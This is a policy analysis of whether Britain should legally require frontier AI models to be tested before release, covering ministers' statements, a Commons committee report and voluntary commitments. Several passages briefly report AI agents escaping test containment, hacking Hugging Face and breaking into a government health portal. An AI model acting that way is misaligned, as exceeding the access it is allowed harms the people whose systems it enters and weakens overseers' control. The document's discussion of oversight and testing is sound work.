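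Pressure for a law grew during 2026. In a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient". In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as patchy and said developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee focused mainly on discrimination and privacy, so its report offers little support for compulsory testing for dangerous capabilities. Chi Onwurah's letter to Narayan, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is more relevant. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

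Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a replacement. He told MPs in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement on that summer's incidents, offered £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, but no testing law. He argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If he was right, the incidents support enforcing security rules more than they support compulsory testing, especially as the institute itself was one of the organisations that failed to contain their agents.

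### What did ministers announce in October?

In his speech of 12 October, Narayan told developers "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*), but no law allows him to enforce this.

The legal part of his plan was amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber risks. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), the amendments would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, including near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effect would depend on which organisations had to report, which models counted as "frontier" and what counted as an incident. If only hospitals and power companies have to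 report, developers will have no new duty. Even if the amendments cover developers, the government will learn about a failure after it has happened, and the institute will still need permission to test a model beforehand.

Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. He was arguing for expert institutions like AISI, but his example also supports the case for a statute, since the 1833 inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's permission.

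The government has not settled on a position. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November, Andy Burnham gave senior MPs four principles for AI, including independent checks by experts who might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He offered them to start a conversation for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and did not announce a bill.

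Six days later, in a BBC interview, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, reported that he had rejected a law to slow AI down. A testing law would not necessarily do that, because a company could lend the institute a model for three weeks without slowing its research. Reynolds's quoted words fit either account. He said it would be "counterproductive" if a legal step led Britain to lose access to frontier models, and that no single country could pass a law for this.

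### The committee's case for powers

*Guardrails for growth*, the Commons committee report of November 2026, makes the most detailed parliamentary case for new powers. At a hearing on 13 October, the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked the companies how they work with the institute. The institute and senior officials appeared last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

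The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British law. It also calls the institute's work "invaluable", credits voluntary cooperation with making it possible, and wants to protect that cooperation. But it objects that cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagree about safety.

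All three problems have public examples. The institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro late and did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and Baker pointed out to Muncaster that the incident took months to be detected and disclosed. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 although the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards.

The committee rightly treats access to models, independent verification, evidence before release and the power to halt a release as separate gaps. If Parliament gave the institute only a right to test, a developer could still release a model after the institute's staff found a serious fault in it. The committee suggests combining five approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, and considers none sufficient alone. It accepts that most leading developers are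 American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction.

The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply would be due in mid-January 2027. No formal reply appears to be public yet. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that his four principles echoed the report, but Reynolds's interview suggests that ministers are unlikely to accept a testing law soon.

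### Best practice instead of law

The institute proposed a different approach in a paper on technical best practice, published on the day of Narayan's speech, in which it states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The paper sets out the practices and controls the institute considers most urgent, which it plans to develop with companies and other experts. The results could later inform formal technical standards.

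This route has one clear advantage over a law on pre-release testing, which is that agreed practices can cover internal use from the start, and experts can revise them faster than Parliament can revise an Act. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, the institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before a pre-release testing law required it to share anything. Such a law, if passed in 2024, would probably already need amending.

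American companies may also accept a technical standard more readily than a British legal order, particularly if American officials help to write it. But the companies that most need to change have the least reason to adopt a voluntary standard.

The Seoul commitments show how this can go wrong. Twenty companies promised to publish a safety policy, with an original deadline of February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Companies are still making new promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles.

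Laws elsewhere have turned some of these promises into duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a model for evaluation and fine a company that refuses. Neither law requires developers to submit every new model for government testing before release, so a British law requiring this would be stricter than both.

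### A company that delivers late

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the easiest case for a law to fix. Google DeepMind is based in London and its parent sells to millions of British customers, so a British court could fine either company and collect the money. Parliament could also remove the ambiguity that helped Google by defining release as the moment when the public can use a model, whatever the company calls it. It could then require companies to give the institute access at least three weeks before release, which is about how long its standard testing takes.

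If the law counted the three weeks back from a model's release in Britain, a company could launch in America first and in Britain three weeks later. The institute would get its full testing period, but criminals abroad would already have the model. Meta staggered a launch in this way in 2023, when it released its social network Threads in Britain in July but kept it out of the EU until December because of uncertainty about EU rules. Counting back from the first release anywhere would prevent companies from launching abroad before the testing was done, but Britain would then be trying to control the timing of launches in other countries. It could enforce that more easily against a company with a laboratory in London than against one that builds its models entirely in California.

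Parliament would also have to define what a company must deliver. eWeek points out that the law would need to specify whether a test covers only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The most serious behaviour in the July 2026 incident happened only because the agents could reach the internet, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed it. A company could also meet its deadline with a version that doesn't work properly, as OpenAI did, apparently by accident, with GPT-5.5's safeguards.

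### A company that never engages

Meta and xAI both have many users in Britain, so a law could reach them through their British business even if they ignored the institute. Narayan said in October that he had stood up to "the richest man in the world" and seen the British position upheld. He presumably meant Elon Musk and the dispute over intimate images produced by xAI's chatbot, Grok. If so, British pressure has already influenced xAI. But people were already using Grok, so anyone could see the harm, whereas officials might not know that an unreleased model exists.

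A law would also make it clearer which companies had refused to supply models. If they had a legal duty to do so, the government would have to decide whether to act against a company that didn't, and MPs could ask why if the government took no action.

Ministers could get part of this benefit without a law. In May 2024 Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee, called for the next government to name developers that do not submit their models for testing, according to Wired-Gov. The government has not done so. Naming might influence a company that cares about its reputation, but it might not influence one that has already decided to ignore the institute.

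Chinese developers of open-weight models are much harder to reach with legal powers. Moonshot, for example, can put a model online without having an office or customers in Britain. Parliament could ban British companies from hosting or using the model, but a ban would not give the institute access before release, and attackers could still download the model abroad.

### A foreign government that forbids sharing

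A British law requiring the companies to share their models might have helped a little in September 2026. The White House had only made a request, so the companies could have told American officials that they had no choice. But they would have had to weigh a British fine against the anger of their own government, and most would probably have accepted the fine.

If the White House had replaced its request with a formal export order, the British law would have been almost useless. Britain could have fined a company for obeying its own government, or banned the model from sale in Britain, but neither would have given the institute's testers access to the model.

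The law might even have made a dispute more likely. Trump had already objected to "globalist" interference with American models, and a British demand for every new model would have given him a specific grievance. Reynolds's argument that one country can't solve this alone is strongest here. An agreement with Washington could achieve what a British statute can't, so Burnham's third principle, independent verification, could matter more than a domestic bill if the United States accepted it.

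### Would compulsion make developers less open?

Some of the help behind the institute's best-documented results, such as Anthropic's list of known weaknesses, would be hard to require by law. A law can require a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it can't easily make an engineer mention a problem that nobody has asked about. If an answer could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would also want to check it first, so a reply that used to take an hour might take a week.

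Britain has reduced this problem in aviation by separating investigation from punishment. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash, but its job is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Parliament could similarly give a regulator the power to demand models and leave the institute to test them, so that the institute's researchers would not have to become enforcement officers. Developers would still be somewhat guarded, because a bad result could reach the regulator.

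A compulsory system would also put new demands on the institute. If companies had been barred from releasing a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, ministers would have had to delay at least five models or waive the rule in September 2026, while the institute's riskiest cyber tests were on hold. A law that gave the institute the right to test models, but let companies release them without waiting for the results, would avoid this problem.

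Reynolds's worry about losing access is reasonable but hard to weigh. American companies still sell their models in the EU despite its binding rules, although the EU is a much larger market than Britain and they would lose more money by leaving it. Britain also lost early access to Mythos 5.1 without passing any law, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee access.

### When the institute and a company disagree

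Voluntary testing cannot stop a developer from releasing a model despite the institute's concerns. Only a power to block the release could do that, and in September 2026 the government rejected a similar proposal for an emergency "kill switch". It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

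That argument is good for open-weight models and for attackers who work from abroad, but weaker for closed models. A developer threatened with losing its British customers would have a reason to fix the fault, and could apply the fix in every country. The threat might therefore protect people outside Britain too, even if ministers never carried it out.

To use such a power, ministers would have to decide how much risk is unacceptable. The institute's tests have no pass mark, and the committee listed the lack of agreed risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified. If the government blocked a release, the developer would go to court and ask which limit its model had exceeded. At present, the only limits are those that companies set for themselves under the Seoul commitments.
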